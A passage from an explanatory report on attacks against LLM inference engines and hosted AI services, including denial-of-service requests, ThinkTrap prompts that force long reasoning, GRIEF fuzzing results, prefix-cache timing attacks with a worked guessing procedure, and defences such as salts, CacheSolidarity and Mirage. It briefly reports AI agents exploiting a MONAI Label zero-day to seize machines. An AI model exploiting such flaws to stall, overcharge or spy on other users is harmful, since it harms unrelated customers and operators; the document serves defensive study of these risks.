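CISA's list of exploited flaws is one public record of confirmed attacks. According to eSecurity Planet, the seven flaws that CISA added in September 2026 included the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws and one in Kestra, a program for automating tasks. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that in November CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images, which AI agents had used to gain full control of machines that ran it.

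None of these products is an inference engine. The listing confirms that attackers used the Starlette flaw somewhere, but not that they used it to get around vLLM's key. Oligo's researchers documented more than one campaign in which attackers ran their own programs on exposed Ray clusters, but those attackers relied on Ray's lack of a login, not on a flaw in an engine.

The documented takeovers involve software around the engines more than the engines themselves. As for the engines, there is good evidence that strangers use and alter open Ollama servers, and that somebody tried the LMDeploy link flaw on a decoy. It is much harder to find evidence that attackers have broken into a real company's engine with a hostile video or a malformed model file. Such attacks might be rare, or victims might not notice them because an engine that crashes during a failed attempt looks much like one that has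 run out of memory.

Attackers can act quickly once a flaw is public. Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy received the first attempt to exploit the flaw less than 13 hours after the advisory. One decoy cannot establish a typical delay, but 13 hours is too short for an operator who installs updates once a week. Attackers exploited the MONAI Label flaw as a zero-day, before an advisory or a fix was available, so even an operator who installed every update immediately would have been exposed.

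### Little public data on managed services

Outsiders cannot study managed services in the same way. An internet scan finds a provider's front end but does not reveal how many engines are behind it or which versions they run. Decoys do not help much either. HIVE-AI imitated the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a person who wants to attack those companies would send requests to their real servers, so a decoy mostly attracts people looking for an unguarded copy.

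The providers see the traffic, and SentinelLABS says the leading ones have dedicated security and fraud teams, limit request rates and run systems to detect abuse. But they mostly publish reports about customers who misuse a model's answers, such as Anthropic's report on the hacking and fraud operations it disrupted. A customer who sends a hostile file to break into the engine is a different problem, and there are no public figures for managed services comparable to Rapid7's 54.8% or the decoys' 290,887 interactions.

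It would be a mistake to read this silence as safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that somebody attacked a provider's engines last year, and that the provider would publish one such attack in ten. If the provider has published nothing, the chance of an attack falls only slightly:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

If the provider would publish nine attacks in ten, the same lack of reports would lower the chance that an attack had occurred to about 9%. How much a customer can learn from a lack of reports depends almost entirely on how often the provider reports attacks, which customers usually do not know.

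## Whether one customer's requests can stall or corrupt another's

An attacker can harm an engine's other users without breaking into the engine. In one laboratory test, a single client blocked nearly all answers to eight others for 47 minutes by sending valid requests. The same researchers report that one client's requests can change the answers another client receives, though others dispute that flaw. The researchers ran both tests on their own servers, so we can only infer how a hosted service would behave.

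### Small requests with large costs

A server can easily count how many requests a client sends per minute, but one request can use thousands of times as much computing power as another.

vLLM lets a client request several alternative answers to the same prompt. Its security guide warns that the engine sets aside memory and computing time in proportion to the number of answers. A very large number can exhaust the machine's memory and hold up everybody else's requests. If each answer is 500 tokens long, one request at the default limit of 16,384 answers would require about 8.2 million tokens. At 128 answers, the higher of the two limits that the developers suggest for public servers, it would require 64,000.

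Compressed media can also make a small request use a lot of resources. Corgea's *vLLM*, an entry in the security company's database of flaws, describes a 25 MB audio file that expanded to about 14.9 GB in vLLM 0.19.0, roughly 600 times its original size. vLLM limited the size of audio files but checked only their compressed size.

The developers now document limits on the unpacked data as well:

| Input | Default limit in vLLM |
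|---|---|
| Alternative answers to one prompt | 16,384 |
| One downloaded media file | 256 MB |
| One image after unpacking | About 179 million pixels, or roughly 680 MB |
| One audio file before unpacking | 25 MB |
| One audio file after unpacking | 10 minutes and 256 MiB |
| One set of embeddings after expansion | 2 GiB |

Operators can change all of these, and setting a media or embedding limit to zero turns it off.

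Several flaws arose because vLLM did not apply its limits everywhere. By default, it takes at most 32 frames from a video. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) reports that one way of sending a video as a series of pictures bypassed this limit, so a single request could contain thousands of frames and crash the server. Version 0.19.0 fixed this. A second entry for the same flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026), gives it a score of 7.5 and says an attacker needs no credential.

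In CVE-2026-116177, vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that accept pictures, changed the image library's maximum picture size when it started. That maximum applies to the whole program, and other parts of vLLM relied on it. According to Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, a stranger could then send a picture that used up the server's memory. The flaw affects versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.25.0, and also has a score of 7.5. Ferris argues that the score understates the trouble because GPU servers are expensive to restart and often run jobs that cannot simply resume.

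vLLM could also apply its limits too late. Before version 0.26.0, two functions that turn a model's raw output into text processed whatever the client supplied before checking its length. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages, notes that a client needed a credential to exploit this. On a service with open sign-up, that would not be much of an obstacle.

Size limits do not help against small but unexpected inputs. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) describes how a one-pixel image could crash vLLM when it ran a model based on Idefics3, another design that accepts images. When an engine crashes, the server loses all requests in progress, and nobody can use it until it reloads the model. An attacker could keep the service down by resending the image after each restart.

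Other engines have similar problems. In November 2026, OffSeq reported that attackers can exhaust the memory of LMDeploy's proxy in versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0 without logging in. But the attack uses a command for connecting engines, which an ordinary chat client has no reason to send.

### A tensor that declares more than it contains

Embeddings in the sparse format can expand much further than audio. The client declares the shape of the full array, and vLLM needs memory for all of it, however little data the client sent:

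memory = rows × columns × bytes per number

An embedding has one row for each token of the prompt, and the model determines the number of columns. Take a model with 4,096 columns and two bytes per number. An honest prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 8 MB. Now suppose a client declares ten million rows but sends only three numbers. Each takes two bytes, plus 16 bytes to record its row and column, so the data comes to 54 bytes plus a short header. The expanded array would need

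10,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 82 GB

which is more than the entire memory of many GPUs. vLLM now compares the declared size with its limit of 2 GiB before it sets aside any memory, and would reject this request.

A much lower limit would cause trouble for honest clients. With the same model, 2 GiB holds 262,144 rows, about the length of the longest prompts that many models accept. The limit also applies to each set of embeddings separately, so if 32 clients each sent a set just below it at once, the server would presumably try to allocate nearly 64 GiB. An operator who accepts embeddings from strangers therefore has to limit how many such requests run at the same time.

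Declaring too large a shape wastes memory. Placing a number outside the declared shape is more dangerous because it can overwrite other data, as in the embedding flaw CVE-2025-62164. vLLM's developers needed several attempts to fix it. The first only turned the feature off by default, and vLLM did not check the positions in some embeddings until version 0.13.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026).

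The check vLLM added later could fail when the server was busy. PyTorch controls the check with one switch for the whole process, which vLLM turned on before loading each array and restored afterward. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) explains that simultaneous loads could interfere with each other's use of the switch, letting an invalid array through. A test that sent one array at a time would not have found this flaw, which version 0.26.0 fixed.

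### Prompts that make a model reason for too long

An attacker can also create extra work by making the model generate more tokens, each of which takes computing time and adds to the KV cache. Models that reason before they answer can produce tens of thousands of tokens, even when the request does not ask for a long answer.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for prompts that have this effect, which needs no access to the model's weights or the provider's machines. The search sends a short prompt, measures the length of the answer, and generates new prompts similar to those that produced the longest answers. The prompts are only 20 tokens long and don't need to make sense to a person.

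The researchers tried the method on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and capped every answer at 4,096 tokens. For four of the models, a search using 10,000 tokens found a prompt whose answer reached this limit. For the others, the search took up to 100,000 tokens and less than an hour. At mid-2025 prices, finding such a prompt cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Older models such as Llama 2 resisted the attack, apparently because they could not write answers that long.

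Prompts found for one model mostly failed on unrelated models, where they usually produced fewer than 800 tokens. They worked better on models trained on the same examples. A provider that changes its model may therefore force an attacker to search again, but the search takes so few resources that this offers little protection.

To see what the prompts do to a server, Li and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four gaming GPUs and sent it ten attack prompts a minute. They chose that rate because some commercial services allow it. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so even without any slowdown, about 40 answers would have been in progress at once:

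10 prompts a minute × 4 minutes = 40

Each additional answer slowed the rest. After 80 prompts, the busiest GPU was using 8 GB of memory, up from at most 4 GB at the start. The server then ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

Limiting the length of answers did not solve the problem. The server stayed stable with a limit of 128 tokens, but that is too short to answer many ordinary questions. It slowed down badly with a limit of 256, and a limit of 1,024 was hardly better than none.

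The researchers tried two other defences on a larger server with eight Huawei processors and a 70-billion-parameter model. The first stopped any answer that kept repeating the same sequences of four tokens. It delayed the collapse only slightly, because the model mostly repeated ideas in different words, and checking every answer slowed the server even before the attack had an effect. The second defence let each request produce a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, before moving it to the back of the queue. This kept the server working when there was one attacker, but honest users with long questions had to wait longer. Li and colleagues expect it to work less well against several attackers at once, because their requests would fill the queue.

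The researchers measured the collapse to 1% of normal capacity only on servers they ran themselves, though the paper's abstract can give the impression that it happened to a commercial service. They sent commercial services only a limited number of trial prompts. The first server also ran Transformers, a general-purpose model library, rather than an engine such as vLLM that specialises in serving many people at once. ThinkTrap is good evidence that an attacker can cheaply find prompts that produce very long answers, even from commercial models, but much weaker evidence that ten such prompts a minute would disrupt the service of a provider with thousands of GPUs.

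### Searching for flaws on busy servers

Most of the attacks described so far would show up in a test that sends requests one at a time. Zhao and colleagues looked for flaws that appear only when requests overlap. Their tool, GRIEF, uses fuzzing, which means generating huge numbers of inputs and checking whether anything goes wrong.

GRIEF is a fuzzer that varies a timed script for a group of clients, where a conventional fuzzer varies the contents of a file or message. The script sets when each client sends a request, how long the prompt is, which prompts start with the same text, and whether a client cancels or disconnects. Each request is valid by itself. GRIEF runs the script on a live server, then makes variations by shifting the times, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two scripts. It keeps the scripts that put the server under unusual strain and varies them further.

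A wrong answer is harder to detect than a crash, because engines can give different answers to the same prompt without any fault. Much of this variation is deliberate, since a model normally picks each token partly at random. Users can turn the randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. Even then, answers from vLLM and SGLang can vary, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

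GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious script under controlled conditions and finds the first token at which the two answers differ. It then compares how likely the replay considers each of the two tokens:

Δ = log P(replay token) − log P(original token)

GRIEF classifies a difference as harmless if the original token is still among the most likely candidates and Δ is small. If the replay gives its own token a probability of 50% and the original token 48%, Δ is about 0.04, and rounding could easily have decided between them. If the probabilities are 95% and 0.1%, Δ is about 6.9, and something other than rounding probably changed the answer. GRIEF can also inspect the engine's records of its KV cache, but it reports a problem in them only if the problem recurs in at least two-thirds of repeated runs.

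The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine with a very small model of 0.5 billion parameters. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities in the paper's text but list only 13 in its table. Of those 13, seven corrupted stored data or mixed up requests, four slowed other clients, and two crashed or hung the server. Eight were in vLLM and five in SGLang. In both the text and the table, the researchers report that the engines' developers confirmed 10, including all seven in the first group. Either 13 or 15 is a high total for such a short search, which suggests that developers had rarely tested these engines this way.

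### One client that stalls eight others

In the clearest of these results, a vLLM flaw lets one client stop everyone else's work. Zhao and colleagues tested eight normal clients alongside one attacker. The attacker sent the same valid request repeatedly, waiting for each answer before sending the next. The researchers have not published the settings that made this request harmful.

| Phase | Requests from normal clients that received a first token | Median time to first token |
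|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3,618 | 12.1 milliseconds |
| During the attack (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 seconds |
| After the attack | 3,552 | 12.2 milliseconds |

The medians imply a slowdown of about 1,550 times, although the paper gives 1,361. Both figures understate the effect because they cover only the 16 requests that got through. After those, the normal clients received nothing until the attacker stopped. The server reported no errors and recovered by itself.

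The GPU was repeatedly idle while the normal clients waited, so they were not simply queued behind a long job. A trace of a similar run showed that the attacker's request created extra work for the CPU, which runs the loop that tells the GPU what to compute next. The operating system kept interrupting that loop, and each interruption delayed every client.

The defence that worked against ThinkTrap's prompts, which moves a long request to the back of the queue, would not have helped much here, because the engine can only rearrange its queue while it is running, and it kept stopping. Limiting requests per minute would not have helped much either, because the attacker sent so few. The operator would need to limit what a customer can ask for in a single request, or run separate engines for customers who don't trust each other.

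A flaw in SGLang can crash the whole server process. SGLang, like vLLM, can load adapters that customise a model. GRIEF found a mix of requests for the plain model and two adapters that made SGLang's record of its loaded adapters wrong. An internal check then failed and shut the server down. GRIEF found the problem in about two minutes, and its script crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

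SGLang accepts each of these requests when it arrives alone. The crash comes a little after the requests that cause it, and the logs show normal work and successful answers until then. An operator who blamed the client that sent the last logged request would probably be wrong. The flaw affects only servers that use adapters, but a provider that hosts many customers' custom models on shared machines is likely to use them.

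### Changed answers and a disputed flaw

A wrong answer can be harder for a customer to notice than a stalled server. CVE-2026-7141 is a reported flaw in how vLLM manages its KV cache. Zhao and colleagues say it let one client's request change the answers another client received, without raising an error.

The test used school-level maths problems, which have known answers, and a model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside the attacker's request. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and another 15 from her mother. Alone, the model gave the correct total of 87. Alongside the attacker's request, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 every time, in text as fluent and well organised as the correct answer.

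Some other cases were less clear. In a problem about chicken feed, the model worked out the correct answer, 20, but kept checking its work until it ran out of space. The scoring method took the last number in the unfinished text, 40, as the answer, although the model had never concluded that the answer was 40.

The attacker could not choose the new answer. The researchers replaced the text of the attacking request with two unrelated texts, and the victim's wrong answers did not change. The attack therefore doesn't work like prompt injection. An attacker could make a competitor's chatbot less reliable, but could not make it recommend a particular product.

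The flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), last updated in August, says that the proposed patch did not fix the problem and that "the existence of this vulnerability is still disputed". It quotes an unnamed third party who suspects that ordinary rounding is the cause. The size of a batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still marked the flaw as disputed in late October.

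Zhao and colleagues can reasonably reply that answers did not change when a normal request ran alongside the victim's, and that GRIEF's replay check is meant to dismiss near ties. Their May 2026 paper also reports that developers had confirmed every flaw in this group.

But some of their evidence fits the rounding explanation quite well. The right and wrong answers to the baby outfit problem are identical until one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2". A model could easily assign almost equal probabilities to these two phrasings, and a fairly small model might then get a later number wrong. The published example doesn't include the probabilities needed to check this. Rounding would also explain why the attacker's words made no difference, since it depends more on the sizes of the requests in a batch than on their content. The comparison with a normal request rules out rounding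 only if that request had the same size and timing as the attacking one.

vLLM has a setting that makes answers independent of how it batches requests. If the wrong answers persist with the setting on, rounding can't be the cause. If they disappear, that would strongly support the third party's explanation.

The flaw has a modest severity score of 5.6, and the record describes an attack as difficult. In *CVE-2026-7141*, Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate, lists three of its AI products as affected, and warns of possible information disclosure. But the experiment with the maths problems did not show that an attacker could read anyone's data.

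The evidence for stalling is much stronger, because rounding cannot explain why clients stop receiving answers. However, it comes from a tiny model on one GPU with eight normal clients. The researchers argue that this strengthens the finding, since a fast GPU running a small model was nowhere near overloaded. Larger models might behave differently, because the GPU spends longer on each token and CPU delays could matter less.

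### Who bears the cost

If a small firm runs its own server that only its staff can reach, the main danger is an accident. An employee's script could send the same kind of request that stalled the eight clients, and colleagues would wait until somebody stopped it. The firm can find the employee and fix the script.

The firm's public chatbot is more exposed, but its developers control what it passes to the engine. If the chatbot accepts only typed text and fixes all settings, including the number of answers, visitors cannot overload the engine with compressed media, embeddings or unusual settings. A visitor can still type a prompt that makes the model reason for a long time, which makes all the others wait.

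On a shared managed service, an attack harms customers who have no connection to the attacker and can't see what is slowing their requests. A large provider can reduce the damage by running many copies of the engine, since a stalled copy affects only the customers whose requests it is handling. Sending each new request to the least busy copy would steer other customers away from the stalled one, but it would also send the attacker's next request to a healthy copy. To keep the attack from spreading, a provider could assign each customer to a fixed set of copies or limit how much computation any single request can use.

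If a customer pays for each token, an attack can be expensive even when nothing slows down. Suppose somebody sends ten prompts a minute and each answer reaches 32,768 tokens, the limit Li and colleagues used on their small server. That comes to

10 × 32,768 × 60 ≈ 19.7 million tokens an hour

At the paper's mid-2025 prices, this would cost about $197 an hour for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $42 for DeepSeek R1, and 39 cents for a small Llama model. These figures are upper limits for that rate because many answers would end sooner.

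The provider charges whoever owns the key, so attackers who use their own accounts pay for the requests they send. The price deters attacks on expensive models but hardly deters attacks on small ones, and Li and colleagues note that some providers offer open models for free. An attacker who goes through the firm's chatbot pays nothing, because the chatbot uses the firm's key. At the Gemini price, an attack that began on Friday evening and went unnoticed for 60 hours could cost the firm nearly $12,000.

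The firm can protect itself with a spending limit, if the provider offers one. But an attacker who uses up the limit takes the chatbot offline until the firm raises it or the next billing period begins. A separate limit for each visitor would be better, but the chatbot has to enforce it.

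## Whether one customer can learn another's prompts

Under some conditions, one client can find out what another client of the same engine has asked. The best-studied method uses the prefix cache. An attacker guesses how somebody's prompt begins, and a fast answer confirms the guess. Unlike the memory leak in Ollama, this attack never returns the victim's text, so attackers learn only what they guess correctly. Two other weaknesses, in llama.cpp and vLLM, can give one client another's conversation or an answer about another's picture.

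### How a fast answer confirms a guess

In vLLM, the timing attack is tracked as CVE-2025-46570. Suppose a law firm uses an application that runs on a shared engine and starts every prompt with a client's name, followed by 1,600 tokens of standard instructions. An attacker with an account on the same service wants to know which of ten companies has hired the firm. The attacker knows the standard instructions because the application's maker published them.

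1. A lawyer sends a prompt about one of the ten companies. The engine processes it and keeps the results in its KV cache.
2. The attacker sends the same opening ten times, each time with a different company's name, and asks for a very short answer.
3. Nine of the names are wrong. The mismatch falls in the first block, so the engine can reuse nothing and processes the whole opening again.
4. The tenth name is right. The engine finds the lawyer's blocks and skips almost all the work.

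If the engine processes 4,000 tokens a second and everything else takes 100 milliseconds, the times to first token are roughly

wrong name: 100 + 1,600 / 4,000 × 1,000 = 500 milliseconds

right name: 100 milliseconds

The attack works well here because the secret comes before a long text that the attacker knows. If the name came after the instructions, every guess would reuse the instructions, and a correct guess would save only one more block of 16 tokens, or about 4 milliseconds. Ordinary variation in network delay could easily hide that difference.

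Other engines reuse prefixes too. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* lists similar features in SGLang, llama.cpp and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM.

### How clear the signal is

The vLLM project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, and vLLM's security guide both give an AUC of 0.99 for eight shared tokens. The test used a 70-billion-parameter model on one GPU, and the researchers reduced vLLM's block size from 16 tokens to 2. The result therefore does not show that eight tokens are enough to attack a vLLM server with default settings.

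The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a cached request gets its first token sooner than an uncached one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that every cached request in the test was faster than every uncached one. With only one token in common, the advisory's AUC was 0.571, which is close to guessing, although the advisory describes it as enough to distinguish cached from uncached requests reasonably well.

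Ibrahim and colleagues tested llama.cpp with four models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they timed 50 cached and 50 uncached requests, first on the same machine and then over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. Cached requests produced a first token after 20 to 318 milliseconds, and uncached ones after 786 to 2,998. Timing distinguished cached from uncached requests with an AUC of 1.000 for all four models in both settings.

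They also simulated worse connections by adding random delays to the recorded times. Separation remained complete when the delays had a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. At 500 milliseconds the AUC ranged from 0.85 to almost 1, and at 1,500 milliseconds it fell below 0.7 for three of the models. (The paper seems to have mixed up some model names here. Phi-4 resists the delays best, although Gemma has by far the largest gap between cached and uncached requests.)

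A gap of a second or more is easy to detect, but a busy commercial service is likely to have a smaller one. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured smaller gaps in vLLM with shorter prefixes, smaller models and faster GPUs. The gap almost vanished at high request rates, because time spent waiting in the queue outweighed the time saved by the cache. An attacker would presumably do better when traffic is low.

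### Why recovering an unknown secret is harder

The attacker in the law firm example had a list of ten names. A longer list produces more false matches, and the AUC gives their average number:

wrong guesses faster than the right one = wrong guesses × (1 − AUC)

With nine wrong names and an AUC of 0.99, an average of 0.09 wrong names get a faster answer than the right one, so the right name gets the fastest answer at least 91% of the time. If the attacker has no list of names and tries every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, about 500 wrong tokens would, on average, get a faster answer than the right one.

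Repeating the measurement would normally remove such errors, but the engine caches each guess, so even a wrong guess is fast the second time. The attacker can wait for the engine to discard the guess, but by then the engine may also have discarded the victim's prompt.

Attackers can shorten the search by guessing one part of a prompt at a time. Suppose a prompt contains a patient's name and then a medical condition, and the attacker has 500 candidates for each, which makes 250,000 combinations. If the engine can match one token at a time, the attacker can find the name first and then the condition, in at most 1,000 guesses. But if both fall in the same 16-token block, vLLM finds a match only when the whole block is right, so the attacker may need up to 250,000 guesses, or more if the block contains other unknown words. Attackers can't move the block boundaries, because any change to the earlier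 text breaks the match.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) demonstrated early versions of these attacks and recommended that engines share cached text only in units of at least two tokens. vLLM's default unit is much larger. SGLang tracks its cache token by token, which makes it easier for an attacker to guess a prompt piece by piece.

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, ran three published attacks on an SGLang server without defences. The table gives the share of secrets recovered.

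| What the attacker looked for | 1.8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a private term, from 467 candidates | 6.2% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
| A name and a medical condition, from 500 candidates each | 0% | 34.2% | 59.4% |
| One sensitive token, from the order of the answers, with up to 10,000 guesses | 67.6% | 81.8% | 68.8% |

The first two attacks measure time, so they work best on the largest model, which takes longest to process uncached text. The third attack uses the order in which answers arrive, so it doesn't require a precise clock. SGLang can serve the requests with the longest cached match first, so the attacker sends up to 50 guesses together and sees which answer comes back first. This worked even on the small model, where the time differences were mostly too small to detect.

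These success rates are high, but the researchers made the test easier for the attacker by letting the server handle only one request at a time. They also assumed that the attacker knows or has guessed everything before the secret.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, could not extract prompts token by token from commercial services. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token spoils every later guess. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, for example, the chance of getting 20 tokens right in a row is about 12%. They also considered the earlier laboratory attack an unlikely threat in practice, because it ran without network delay, cleared the cache between measurements and needed more than 200 measurements per token. They did not rule out better attacks, especially on prompts that insert personal details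 into a known template.

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. This makes guessing easier because the attacker no longer needs the exact words, and a match saves the time it takes to generate a complete answer. Yan and Zhang tested an undefended semantic cache with 40 medical topics. They identified the topic somebody had asked about in 96% to 99% of trials when choosing from ten candidates, and in 54% to 62% when choosing from all 40.

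### What commercial services share

Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and October 2024, using accounts they had opened to play both victim and attacker. The victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker account then sent one that matched the first 95% of it. The researchers compared response times for 250 of these matching prompts with those for 250 completely new prompts. They counted a difference only if the probability of it arising by chance was below one in 100 million. The most expensive tests cost $1.69 to $8.44 each.

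Researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. At OpenAI, this was an embedding model. The OpenAI chat model they tested shared its cache only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's model, which matched Anthropic's documentation.

The researchers reported their results to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model.

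Pennas and colleagues later surveyed the documented policies of five large services:

| Service | Customers who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Members of one organisation |
| Anthropic | Users of one workspace, a division of an organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of one subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of one account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users of one project |

None of these lets unrelated organisations share a cache. Anthropic used to separate caches by organisation and now separates them more finely. OpenAI also warns customers that timing can reveal cached text. vLLM, by contrast, shares one cache among all requests unless the operator or the clients prevent it.

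Separating caches by account fails if an intermediary sends all its users' requests through the same account. OpenRouter is a gateway that gives its users access to many providers' models, normally with its own credentials. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. None of the three providers shared a cache between two accounts that used it directly, including Fireworks, which had shared one between accounts in the 2024 audit. But all three shared a cache between two OpenRouter users who sent the same kinds of requests through the gateway.

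Fahey found cached text in every cross-user test on Groq but in only 4.8% of those on OpenAI, perhaps because requests to OpenAI went to different servers. Fahey didn't need to time the replies from either provider, because they included the number of tokens that had come from the cache. For Fireworks, the evidence came from timing.

OpenRouter's users stopped sharing caches when they supplied their own provider keys. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter on 14 November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey gave it access. The tests used random prompts and one model per provider, so they show that OpenRouter's users shared caches, but they do not show that anyone read a real prompt this way.

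The small firm's chatbot is in the same situation on a smaller scale. The provider treats the firm as one customer, so all the chatbot's visitors share the firm's cache.

### A saved conversation and somebody else's picture

Ibrahim and colleagues found a more direct leak in llama.cpp. An operator can let its server save a conversation's state so that a client can resume it later without the server processing everything again. The server checked that a client had a valid key, but not that the saved conversation belonged to that client.

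In the test, one client saved a conversation that contained a secret, and a second client with a different valid key tried to restore it. This worked in all 200 trials, 50 for each of four models. The researchers then asked the model to continue the restored conversation, and the secret appeared in 126 of the 200 answers. Two models repeated it in every trial, one in half of its trials, and Phi-4 in only one. Even when the secret did not appear in the answer, the second client had already loaded the victim's conversation.

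The attack works only if the operator has turned on saving and the attacker specifies which conversation to restore. The researchers controlled both clients, so the trials don't show how easily an outsider could find the right conversation. But the attack doesn't involve guessing the text, and network delay or server load wouldn't prevent it. It also shows that separate keys don't isolate clients' data if the server never checks whether the key belongs to the data's owner.

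vLLM mixes up pictures that have the same identifier, which is a similar problem of ownership. This can happen by accident, but a client can also reuse another client's identifier on purpose, ask a question about the picture, and get an answer that describes the victim's picture. This would be easy in an application that uses file names or customer numbers as identifiers.

The developers recommend a cache salt as well as random identifiers. A salt separates only the stored blocks of prompt text, but the mix-up also affects two other caches that hold processed images, so a salt is probably not enough if the identifiers are predictable. A provider could add its own secret to every identifier to avoid relying on its customers.

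### Secret salts and their cost

According to OSV, vLLM 0.9.0 fixed CVE-2025-46570. The fix lets clients add a salt to each request. An operator who upgrades but doesn't use salts is still exposed.

Each block's hash includes the hash of the block before it, so a salt in the first block prevents the whole prompt from matching cached prompts that have a different salt. The salt has to be secret, because if a service used account names as salts, an attacker could still test guesses by adding the victim's account name to each one. The vLLM developers recommend a random 256-bit value for each user, or for each group whose members may share cached blocks.

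Giving each customer a separate salt makes the engine repeat work. Suppose 100 customers use an application with the same 1,600 tokens of instructions. The engine would process and store the instructions once without salts, but 100 times with a salt for each customer, even though the instructions are no secret. A salt can't keep the instructions shared while separating only the private text that follows them.

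In Yan and Zhang's tests, salts and similar forms of separation raised the median time to first token by 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model. Gu and colleagues expected a much smaller slowdown, because unrelated users seldom start their prompts with the same long text. Research cited by Pennas and colleagues found that up to 30% of requests share an opening with another user's. The slowdown is probably small if every customer has a different application and large if thousands of people use the same one. The big providers separate their customers anyway, so they evidently find the slowdown acceptable.

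### Defences that keep some sharing

Pennas and colleagues designed CacheSolidarity, also known as PrefixWall, to keep public text shared. Each stored block records which customer created it, and the system flags a block when a second customer reuses it. Customers can then reuse text beyond the flagged block only if they created that text themselves. Common instructions stay in the shared cache, but an attacker who guesses wrong once learns nothing from further guesses about what follows.

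This leaves two gaps. The attacker's first guess may be right, and if the secret is in the first block, as in the law firm example, there is no earlier block to flag. In four public collections of prompts, at most 1.35% of prompts had sensitive text in the first block, and a language model guessed the sensitive text on the first attempt in 1.5% to 5% of cases. Overall, CacheSolidarity protected about 96% of the prompts, with up to 30% lower latency than full separation. Pennas and colleagues recommend full separation for anyone who needs absolute security.

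Yan and Zhang's defence, Mirage, keeps the whole cache shared and hides the time difference when a user seems to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. Mirage answers the first normally, but holds back each later answer until an uncached request would have finished, while the GPU does other work. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a legitimate user's first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418. None of the three attacks in the table recovered more than 0.4% of secrets.

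However, Mirage keeps a separate count for each signed-in user, so someone with 500 accounts could apparently make 500 guesses without delay, enough to try a whole list of names. Getting that many accounts is not hard on a service with open sign-up. CacheSolidarity should handle this better, because its flag stays on the block no matter which account triggered it.

### Who could spy on whom

OSV's *vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025) gives the vLLM timing flaw a severity score of only 2.6. The score is for a difficult attack that requires an ordinary account and reveals limited information. That description fits a shared managed service, but the small firm's public vLLM server has no key, so a stranger could time requests without an account. The tests of the llama.cpp attack used a valid key, and an attacker who reuses a picture's identifier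 needs the same access as any other user of the server.

Someone who runs a model on a laptop that nobody else can reach is not at risk from these attacks, because the only prompts in the cache are their own. On a shared office server, employees may be able to learn each other's prompts even if no outsider can connect. Gu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive whose prompts contain business information that other staff should not see. A curious colleague may know the company's templates and have a short list of likely answers. Timing differences are also easy to measure when the office network adds little delay and the server is lightly used. A separate salt for each employee would stop the timing attack, but separate keys wouldn't help.

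Visitors to the firm's chatbot are less able to use this attack than colleagues, because they control only the text after the chatbot's own instructions. If the chatbot puts each customer's name and account details before the question, a visitor's prompt won't match anyone else's from that point on. If it adds nothing personal, visitors could test guesses about how other people's questions begin, unless the developers give each visitor a separate salt.

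Dedicated machines keep other tenants out of the engine's cache, but the firm's own staff and visitors still share it. On shared machines, a customer has to rely on the provider to separate accounts. Customers who go through a gateway also need to know whose account it uses.

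## How far a breach of a managed platform can spread

An attacker who takes over part of a managed platform could get other customers' prompts, models and passwords in bulk, whereas timing attacks on a prefix cache reveal only one correct guess at a time. Providers try to prevent this by keeping customers' programs apart, but researchers have repeatedly found that separation weak. It is less certain that an attacker sending ordinary requests to a model could get far enough to exploit the weakness.

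### Three platforms that ran customers' code

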